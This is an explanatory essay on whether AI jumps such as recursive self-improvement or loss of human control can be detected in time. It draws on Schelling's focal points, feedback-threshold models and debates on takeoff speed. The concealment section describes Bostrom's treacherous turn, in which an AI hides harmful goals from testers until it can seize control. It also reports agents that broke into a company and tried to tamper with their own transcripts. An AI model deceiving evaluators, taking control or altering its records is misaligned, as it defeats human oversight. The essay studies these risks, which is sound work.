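# AI discontinuities that become visible only after they are crossed

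## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) mostly improves gradually, and the people who use it, regulate it or defend against it adjust to each new model. But a few possible developments might make earlier rules and defences stop working altogether. For example, AI systems could take over the research that produces better AI systems, or people could lose the power to correct or switch off systems they had come to depend on. A change like this, which makes the situation different in kind, is a qualitative jump, or discontinuity. One line of argument holds that nobody can recognise such a jump until it has already happened. If so, anyone who wants to stop short of it must choose an earlier stopping point using something measurable, such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. But compute rises smoothly, so any particular threshold looks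 arbitrary.

Suppose two rival states sincerely agree to stop before AI begins to improve itself rapidly. They could still have trouble telling when to stop. In January, AI systems write most of the code for the next model while people choose the experiments. By April, the systems propose the experiments and people approve them. By July, people approve nearly everything, because the systems are usually right and the queue is long. No single event in these months marks the start of rapid self-improvement, so each government can say in good faith that it has kept the agreement while suspecting that the other has not. If the rapid phase did begin in May, they might work that out only in autumn, from the records.

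### Focal points and firebreaks

The worry about where to stop comes from nuclear strategy, and above all from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling began with people who want to make the same choice but cannot talk to each other. He put puzzles to a few dozen people, a sample he called unscientific. One puzzle asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, whose trains arrive at Grand Central. Schelling's term for such an option is a focal point, which people choose because each expects the other to see it as the obvious choice.

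A focal point has to be unique, but it doesn't have to be fair or even sensible. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Rivals behave in much the same way. In another of the puzzles, two commanders each wanted as much territory as possible without a fight, and each had to draw a boundary without consulting the other. Most drew it along the river, and the fifteen who didn't drew fourteen different lines. Schelling thought open bargaining worked similarly. The best defence of a focal point is to ask, "If not here, where?" A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, while one who retreats to 49 looks as if he will keep retreating.

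A limit in war has to be one that each side can expect the other to recognize. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, and both could understand "no gas" without explanation. A rule allowing some gas would have had to specify when it was allowed, such as only against soldiers, only by the defender, or only after a warning. Several of those rules might have been fairer or more useful, but neither side could expect the other to choose the same one.

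Schelling took up the harder case of small nuclear weapons in an appendix. By the late 1950s engineers could build nuclear weapons small enough for local use by ground troops, and some strategists concluded that a small one was just another piece of artillery. That may have been true of its physical effects, but Schelling replied that limits in war come from what each side expects the other to treat as a limit, not from physical effects. Nuclear weapons can be built in an almost unbroken range of sizes, so governments could draw a line anywhere, but no point in the range has a better claim than the points next to it. He proposed an exercise in which everyone writes down a limit on nuclear weapons and all win a prize if the limits match. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and discrete would find partners, and that people who wrote anything more elaborate would find few or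 none. This was only a prediction, though it fits what happened with the crossroads.

A rule of "no nuclear weapons" is easier to keep than "only small ones", even though the second rule would forbid less. Strategists came to call the gap between conventional and nuclear war a firebreak, after the strip that foresters clear so that a fire cannot cross. The term describes a gap between two kinds of action that makes it natural to stop there. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), describes the fight over the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills by radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that because it looked so tolerable, commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use other nuclear weapons, and that after that there would be no natural stopping place.

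Schelling's own advice to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 met the same objection. He proposed that any nuclear strikes be few and selective, to signal resolve. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* quotes Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, as replying that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the United States would then hit them with twelve.

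A limit like "no nuclear weapons" is self-enforcing. There is no court or police force to uphold it, so each side keeps to it because it expects the other to, and because it fears that if this limit fails the two may not find another in time. This works only if both sides can recognise a breach. In the Korean War, as Schelling tells it, the Americans did not attack airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, which made no military sense but kept the limit visible to both sides.

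For a line to be good, both sides must be able to observe a crossing, and both must find the line more obvious than its neighbours. The first use of a nuclear weapon in war meets both conditions. "Rapid self-improvement" is an obvious place to stop, but nobody may be able to observe it. A limit on training compute is largely observable, though the chosen figure is hardly more obvious than nearby ones.

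Even the nuclear firebreak has needed upkeep. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and wanted to break it down. The taboo later grew stronger partly because years passed without anyone breaking it. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, argued that the firebreak was narrowing again in Russia, Pakistan and several other countries.

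### The jumps in question

The idea that AI might have a threshold of its own goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

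Three terms grew out of that passage. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. It does not require one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process that can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres at once, as long as the gains from each cycle add to the capacity for the next. The fact that AI does a growing share of a laboratory's work does not by itself establish that the gains build on each other in this way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a similar distinction to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved the term for improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task.

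An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up without needing more human effort. Recursive self-improvement might instead fizzle out, leaving AI only somewhat better.

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems they depend on. Scribner (2026), in the news explainer *What "RSI" means*, treats self-improvement as a danger when combined with weak human control, not in itself. Self-improvement and loss of control can also occur separately. For example, a society could hand over so much work to AI of ordinary ability that it could no longer take it back.

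None of these definitions fixes a date for the two states. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting at which a working group tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members soon found that they meant different things by the term. If it applies when people still have to do some of the steps, recursive self-improvement seems to have begun already. It is also unclear whether the term applies when people only supply hardware and approve proposals, since they might go on approving proposals long after they had stopped understanding them.

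### The argument, step by step

Put together, these ideas give an argument in five steps.

1. A self-enforcing limit needs a line that both sides can see before either crosses it.
2. The AI jumps that differ in kind become visible only afterwards.
3. So the line must sit upstream, short of the danger, on a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself.
4. Proxies are continuous, so any value on them is arbitrary.
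5. So the weakness that a natural line would have cured returns.

The opening step holds for some rivalries and not for others, and a small game in Conitzer's paper helps to show which. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to whoever does it. If anyone starts, both players suffer an expected damage *r*, and a second process adds no further damage, as when the technology turns out to be either fatal or harmless whoever runs it. A player who starts gets 1 − *r*, a player who abstains while the other starts gets −*r*, and if both abstain each gets 0. With *r* = 3/2, one player's results are these:

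| | Rival starts | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Abstain | −3/2 | 0 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual starting are both stable. Which one occurs depends on what each player expects of the other, and this is why a visible line is useful. If *r* is below 1, each player does better by starting whatever the rival does, and no line will hold just because it is obvious. The game also changes if the damage adds up, so that two processes do 2*r*. With *r* = 3/4 it then becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, but both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0. Seeing the line clearly would not prevent this; they would need penalties or some other outside enforcement. The five steps therefore concern states that would rather both stop, and would stop if they trusted the other to.

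Step 2, that the jumps become visible only afterwards, covers two easily confused situations. There may be a real threshold that nobody can see at the time, perhaps because measurement lags. Or the change may be gradual, with no threshold. The 2022 post *Where are the red lines for AI?* asks what a worldwide law against "dangerous AI" would prohibit, and predicts grey areas that grow steadily more dangerous, with no exact criterion. Gradual change makes it as hard to draw a natural line as a hidden threshold does, but it is much less frightening because people can notice things getting worse.

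Moving the line earlier has drawbacks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work. Even supporters found them hard to specify, because the more precise a threshold is, such as a particular test score, the less closely it matches the risk that prompted it. One participant added that a line set too early could hold back useful work.

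Step 4 may claim too much. The same post on red lines lists properties that might make a system dangerous. Most are matters of degree, such as computing power, complexity and breadth of ability, but the post also separates systems that keep learning and changing after release from systems that train once and then stay fixed. That looks more like a difference in kind, and it comes earlier in the causal chain than the danger itself. It is unclear whether it tracks the danger well enough.

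The conclusion also needs two premises that are not in the list. One is that late recognition comes too late to reverse the change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts this in its starkest form, calling recursive self-improvement a "point of no return". In its scenario, a system reaches superintelligence within weeks and then acts in hours, while officials need days or weeks just to understand a threat. The scenario is hypothetical, and whether the change could be reversed depends a lot on what the jump produces. Conitzer found people at the meeting imagining very different things. Some pictured AI that hacks and proves theorems far more easily but stays mostly inside computers. Others pictured AI running factories and building robots, or acting in ways that humans could not follow. A government that noticed late might still recover from software that hacks too well, but it could hardly reverse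 a change it did not understand. Conitzer is not sure how anyone would argue that one of these outcomes is more likely than another.

The other missing premise is that an arbitrary line is a weak one. Schelling's evidence on this is mixed. When asked to name the same sum of money as everyone else, almost all of his respondents wrote a power of ten, so round numbers do attract people, but the most popular sum, a million dollars, drew only 12 of 41. Precedent and publicity can make people converge on a line even when the number itself does not. The thirty-eighth parallel, an arbitrary line across Korea, became a powerful focal point for the stalemate there. When governments shared out the cost of relief after the Second World War, they passed over many cleverer formulas and settled on 1 per cent of national product. Conitzer remarks that the decision to start recursive self-improvement may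 have no sharp boundary, but that people could create one by defining a red line. Negotiators have agreed on numbers before, in arms control and other fields, so arbitrary lines are at least possible.

People who accept every step of the argument conclude that no limit on these jumps will hold by itself, so restraint requires either inspection and penalties or staying far away from the danger. People who expect gradual change think it will be visible, because AI research will speed up over a long enough period, and with enough signs, for governments to notice and react. A third group agrees that the jump may be invisible but rejects the conclusion. They would choose a number early, leave a wide safety margin (the distance, in capability or time, between the limit and the suspected danger), and rely on public agreement to make that number the obvious limit.

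They disagree about whether warning signs will appear before the crossing and, if not, how much time will remain. They also disagree about whether a proxy chosen today will still track the danger in a few years, and whether rivals would stop at a threshold whose exact value nobody can justify. The dispute about warning signs affects the others, because a government that expects months of visible warning will think an early limit gives up useful work for nothing.

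## Why the decisive jumps might be recognised only afterwards

The claim that the world will recognise a jump in AI only afterwards can mean that the jump has no exact date, that the measurements arrive late, or that someone hides it. Latin turned into French gradually, so better records would not supply a date for the change. Recessions do have dates, but economists learn them late. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had started in December 2007. Faster statistics would help in such cases. An embezzler's thefts also have dates, but the owners miss them because the embezzler keeps the books, so faster statistics would help only if someone else produced them.

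Arguments for late recognition often run these claims together. The mechanisms behind them are quite different, though, and none supports all three.

### A feedback threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI to uranium in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to less than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to more than one. Adding uranium moves that average smoothly from just under one to just over it, and the neutrons behave the same way on both sides of the threshold.

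AI research could work like this. Let *C* be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let *S* be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of hardware. Suppose that

S = C^r

so that each doubling of *C* doubles *S* *r* times over. Now let AI do all the research. Better software means more AI researchers running on the same chips, so effort builds up at a rate equal to the software level:

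dC/dt = S

*C* then grows at the proportional rate *S*/*C*, and *S* grows *r* times as fast as that. Because *C* equals S^(1/r), the result is

growth rate of S = r · S^(1 − 1/r)

If *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and growth stays steady. If *r* is 1.1, the exponent is 1/11, and each doubling of the software speeds up growth by about 6.5 per cent. If *r* is 0.9, the exponent is −1/9, and each doubling slows growth by about 7.4 per cent.

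The table compares these cases, with *r* = 1.5 added. Each path starts at a pace that would double the software in twelve months if it held.

| *r* | Change in growth rate per doubling | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −7.4% | 12.5 months | 17.0 months | 24.9 months |
| 1.1 | +6.5% | 11.6 months | 9.0 months | 6.6 months |
| 1.5 | +26% | 10.7 months | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |

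The path with *r* = 0.9 fades, while the path with *r* = 1.1 would reach infinity after about sixteen years, though in practice some limit would stop it first. Yet the two finish their first doubling less than a month apart, and nobody measures software progress that finely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A 6 per cent change would not be detectable in a range that wide.

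The model is heavily simplified. It holds computing hardware constant, so every gain comes from software, and it applies only once AI does all the research. If experiments need more computing power as AI systems get larger, a hardware shortage could stop the process, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The model also keeps *r* fixed, although physical limits must eventually push it below 1. And it treats doubling the number of AI researchers as doubling the research effort, although in reality they would duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues use a more general version in which *r* is the ratio λ/β, where λ measures how much extra progress comes from putting more researchers to work at once and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

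Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. Davidson, who has written much of the recent work on the subject, also co-wrote Chan and Winter, which reports central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so the first two include values on both sides of 1.

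More data would narrow these ranges, but some of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count. Ho and Whitfill had to approximate research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Their data also come from years when computing power grew alongside software, so some of the progress that appears to come from software may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues think this would make the estimates of *r* too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training would make them too low.

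The table offers some comfort, because a threshold that is hard to detect also takes longer to have serious effects. At *r* = 1.1, the fifth doubling still takes nine months. At *r* = 1.5 the danger arrives much sooner, but the change is also easier to detect early, since growth is a quarter faster after one doubling. Progress accelerates faster still in the worked example in Chan and colleagues, which starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and averages the three fields, so that each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, by which time a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. After the first three doublings, ten and a half months in, the pace would have a little more than doubled, and anyone with the companies' figures would probably notice. They would then have about six months before the pace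 was ten times today's, which is little time for one government to act, let alone for two rival governments to agree.

The slow start is less comforting if the feedback gets stronger over time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an extreme case, a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, computers take two years to double in speed. AI running on those computers designs the next ones, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speeds become infinite at the end of year four. After two years, half the time to that point has passed, and observers have seen only one doubling, at the ordinary pace.

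Ord does not expect anything to reach infinity, and argues that growth may fall well short of this picture because each cycle of the loop takes time. Someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If the time per cycle cannot fall below some minimum, only finitely many cycles fit into any period, so the curve cannot become vertical however large the improvement per cycle. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, which Ord regards as the default for this kind of loop. Progress also arrives in steps that may be months or years long, so observers get roughly one new reading per generation, and they need several to tell a bend in the curve from noise.

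All of this concerns a world in which AI already does all the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) drops that assumption and allows for people still taking part in the research. Its threshold is the ratio χa/σ, where *a* is how much a better AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, approval and the other steps on the way into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the ratio is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

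A company could cross the threshold without releasing a new model or improving on any test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is twice σ but only 45 per cent of the potential gain gets through the company's review process, so the ratio is 0.9. If the company then improves its reviews so that 55 per cent gets through, the ratio rises to 1.1, which is above the threshold. Burtsev concludes that the transition need not happen at any particular level of ability. The speed of progress does not prove whether it has happened, because plenty of money and hardware can produce fast progress below the threshold, while amplification just above it is very slow. With a ratio of 1.1 and a six-month development cycle, a small lead would take at least three and a half years to double.

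By the same mathematics, a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together when none of them has crossed it alone. If two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from what they learn of the other's, their combined ratio is 1.1. Inspectors at either one would still correctly report that it was below the threshold. If the laboratories were in rival countries, both governments could truthfully certify that they had kept to an agreement not to cross.

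Even so, people can try to measure how far away such a threshold is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human effort or computing power. The condition holds if a one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent in the period since coding agents appeared, and they think this effect has been growing.

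That estimate is rough because it relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer data on how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how research spending is split between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The companies have these figures but mostly have not published them.

No event marks the crossing, but a quantity underlies it, and much of the difficulty is that the data are late and private. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they stacked layers of uranium and graphite, and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. An untrained visitor would have seen only another layer of bricks. Fermi knew what to count, but AI researchers have no comparable theory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because nobody knows exactly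 what separated humans from chimpanzees, nobody can say how far a given AI is from a similar change.

### Concealment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that an AI could hide how dangerous it is. He argued that developers cannot establish that an AI is safe by watching it in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well, because almost any system that would benefit from release has a reason to behave well until then, whatever it would do afterwards. A system that had harmful goals and understood its own position would therefore cooperate while it was weak and stop cooperating once people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this switch the treacherous turn.

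The change would be abrupt even if ability grew smoothly. Suppose a system values taking control at 1, being shut down after a failed attempt at 0, and continuing to cooperate at 0.3. It does best to cooperate whenever its chance of success is below 30 per cent. It therefore behaves the same way at 1, 15 and 29 per cent, but tries to take control once the chance rises above 30 per cent.

Developers can learn very little from a long record of good conduct in this situation. Suppose they start with a 10 per cent estimate of the chance that the system is of the treacherous kind. If both kinds pass every test, the chance is still 10 per cent after a thousand passes. If the treacherous kind slipped up in 2 per cent of tests, however, a hundred clean results would lower the chance to about 1.5 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how good such a system is at hiding, and on whether it becomes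 good at hiding before it has anything to hide. A system that acquired harmful goals first would reveal them. Chan and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which investigators discovered.

Bostrom thought that the years before the treacherous turn might be reassuring. In his story, early driverless cars and military drones cause accidents, and later, smarter versions cause fewer. People learn from long experience that more intelligence makes these systems safer, which is true of every system they have seen so far.

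A turn of this kind does not require deceit. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can only do this by behaving in ways the sponsor likes. Later it becomes able to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which works much better. The goal is the same throughout, and the system may never have pretended anything. In this version there is nothing hidden to find in its earlier behaviour. To reveal how the system would choose, a test would have to present it with the later option, which the testers would first have to think of.

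People might also conceal a decisive jump. A company or government that had started rapid self-improvement might have good reason to hide it, and could do so for a while, because companies use new systems internally before they sell them. Chan and colleagues warn that a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. For two rival states, concealment by people may be a more pressing problem than concealment by an AI. It is also more familiar, since arms inspectors have dealt with it for decades. Inspectors only need to get inside to uncover what people are hiding, but an AI could mislead even those already inside.

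### Many small handovers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control in which nobody hides anything. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served human interests to some degree, partly because of voting and consumer choice and partly because these institutions have needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on. An institution that treats people too badly loses some of what it needs from them.

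AI that does people's work more cheaply makes firms and governments less dependent on them. A firm that keeps its human staff loses ground to competitors that replace theirs, so each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need of a prosperous and cooperative population. Political scientists have long observed something similar in states that depend on oil revenue. These changes can also reinforce each other, for example when wealth from automated industry pays for lobbying and media that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end with people having almost no influence over the institutions around them and no way to get it back. This would not require a sudden rise in AI ability or an AI system that is trying to take over.

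It can be hard to identify when control was lost. A tax office might start using AI to draft its decisions while officials check every one. A few years later, the officials check one in fifty. Those who could decide difficult cases alone retire, and the office does not replace them. At some point the office can no longer work without AI, though its managers could still buy a different system. Later, every available system depends on the same few suppliers, and so do the courts that hear appeals. People could have reversed each step when it happened, though doing so kept getting harder, and no particular retirement made the arrangement permanent.

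This mechanism supports the claim that the crossing is unmarked more strongly than any other. The feedback threshold at least involves a number that passes 1. Here, complete records of every decision in the tax office would not identify a day on which the crossing happened, and any date would be a convention, like a date for the end of Latin.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives much less support to the idea that nobody would notice in time, because the direction of change is visible. Governments can track the share of income that goes to human workers, or count the decisions that no person has reviewed, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for measures of human influence. People would also have years to object. The worry is that they would go along with the change anyway, because each step brings benefits and anyone who refuses falls behind. Optimists reply that the AI systems could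 help, since a trustworthy adviser would warn its users that they were giving up too much. But a warning does little for a firm whose competitors ignore theirs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether societies can restrain competition, and only partly about whether they can see what is happening.

Something similar could happen inside AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the work, they may lose both the chances to find faults and the expertise to recognise them. If so, a slow loss of control would make a feedback threshold harder to see, because the people responsible for reading the measurements would understand them less and less.

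### No shared alarm

People can see a danger individually and still fail to act on it together. Yudkowsky made this argument in "There's No Fire Alarm for General Artificial Intelligence" (2017), starting from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups. If each student had acted as people do alone, the figure would have been 98 per cent. Of the students seated with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it.

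The usual explanation is that each student saw that the others looked calm and took this as evidence that nothing was wrong, while the others were doing the same. Yudkowsky drew a lesson about fire alarms from this. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, because alarms are often false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that AI would have no such signal. Impressive results would appear, like smoke under the door, and each time some people would find them alarming and others would explain why they were not.

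He also argued that experts would not reliably give the signal. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they flew. Fermi was 90 per cent sure in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the pile in Chicago. Both men misjudged advances they went on to make themselves, and most other people knew less than they did. These cases were selected, and a list of experts who predicted breakthroughs that never came would be at least as long. The examples show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before an advance, but not how often.

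Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021). She accepted that people in groups can hold each other back from responding to a danger, and called such people "groupstruck". But she doubted that a fire alarm was the thing to look for, since people deal with most risks without one. Governments acted on damage to the ozone layer, for instance, after years of accumulating measurements and arguments, without any single event that made it acceptable for everyone to worry. Many smaller events can also make it a little easier to take a danger seriously, such as a respected person speaking up or a survey showing how many others are concerned. If Grace is right, the absence of one decisive signal does not mean that people will wait until it is too late, and those who are worried can do useful things besides waiting for one.

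Yudkowsky's argument supports expecting a delay between individuals noticing a crossing and a group acting on it, in addition to any delay in the measurements. This could happen even if the crossing were clearly marked and detected on time, since everybody in the smoke experiment he cites could see the smoke. The delay matters for two rival states because a self-enforcing limit depends on what each expects the other to do about a breach. But its length is very hard to estimate from a study of students and smoke, and Grace's examples suggest that it varies a great deal with what people do in the meantime.

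### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reported that leading AI researchers had issued a joint warning about AI that automates its own development. The warning, a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, was something like a partial alarm. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft and a co-founder of Anthropic. The last three work for companies competing to build such systems, so it is harder to claim that only outsiders are worried.

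Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress packed into months or less, which they call a "qualitative shift" from the fast but mostly steady progress of recent years. They argue that AI is on course to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. To illustrate the scale, they divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the half a million or so that a model uses to do a day's worth of human research. The result is equivalent to about twenty million researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The comparison assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

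The paper does not predict an intelligence explosion. Besides the shortage of computing power, the possible obstacles it lists are diminishing returns, a lack of training data, tasks that resist automation and the months that a large training run takes. Evidence on several of these is thin, and there is hardly any direct evidence on the last. The paper argues for urgency because so much is at stake and because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

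Its proposals treat the problem mainly as measurements being made late and kept private. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces and the speed at which software gets more efficient. They say that existing reporting laws either miss the use of AI inside companies or do not specify what to report. They also want governments to prepare responses in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. This works only if the evidence comes in early enough, and people who think the crossing is unmarked or hidden would deny that it will. At the central estimates of *r*, the figures would probably show a clear acceleration within a year. They might not if *r* is closer to 1, but there would then be more time to respond.

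The paper also doesn't specify what the indicators would have to show for an intelligence explosion to have begun. According to a note in the passage on detecting the onset, defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Two governments could receive every figure on the list the same day the companies compiled it and still disagree about whether the explosion had begun.

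## Why the change might be gradual and visible in time

The years before an intelligence explosion might be strange enough for everyone to notice, even if nobody could agree on when it began.

### Weaker versions come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 post "Takeoff speeds". A crude version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, so somebody usually builds it first. Christiano added that even a crude version of a very powerful AI would have an enormous effect. Before any AI could run a research laboratory alone, another would run one badly or with a lot of help, and companies would already be making money from it. Similarly, AI that improves itself slowly would come before AI that improves itself quickly. People call this view "slow takeoff", although it implies that AI would change the world sooner than it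 would under a fast takeoff.

Christiano used the argument to forecast that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At growth of about 3 per cent a year, output takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, which every government would notice.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual change. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, so a fairly small biological change seems to have made a huge difference. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers work on usefulness directly and would make a chimpanzee-level system as useful as they could. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a real exception to the pattern of gradual change.

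Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a precursor can exist without giving any useful warning. Fermi's team had an almost critical pile an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. Yudkowsky also expected slow approvals to keep early AI out of much of the economy, so growth might look ordinary until the end. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

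World output may also be a poor measure of the change. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI's part of the economy could grow quickly for years while still being too small to affect the total. A comment on that post offers a simple model in which total output is the sum of AI output and human output. The table applies this model with human output held constant.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy over the previous four years |
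|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 185% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 12% |

Tripling is roughly the dividing line. If AI output grew tenfold each year, AI would supply only about 1 per cent of world output a year before the explosive doubling began. A finance ministry would miss this growth if it watched only total output, but it could see it in AI companies' sales, which would grow tenfold every year. So Christiano's broader point could hold even if his forecast failed, provided that companies sell their best systems rather than keeping them for their own research.

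### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the economy could change so fast. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing a new AI method, turning it into products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. A laboratory might find a better method overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

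Electric power stations brought factories little extra productivity for nearly forty years, until owners rebuilt their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also point out that learning from experience is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing millions of times.

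On recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's share of AI research will grow gradually, with no single moment at which it takes over. They add that the speed of invention hardly matters to their argument, since AI's benefits and harms come mostly from its use.

That is doubtful for AI research. A company that uses AI to build AI is its own customer. It needs no regulator's approval, it already has the staff and data, and computers can check much of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their analysis offers little guidance on what a government might do with a secret system.

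Narayanan later made the exception explicit in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he defended the framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He doesn't expect one soon. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of the automation of its own work, he observes that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report of no significant speed-up in its own progress is consistent with this. Narayanan predicts that people will keep doing the work in between the tasks, because it is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI.

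Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason why that work might resist automation. Recent training methods reward models for answers that a computer can check, so they improve models most in mathematics and code. In a study from the summer of 2026, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference, and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could engineer experiments, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. Narayanan's own group has found similar limits, but he gives them little weight because developers might soon overcome them.

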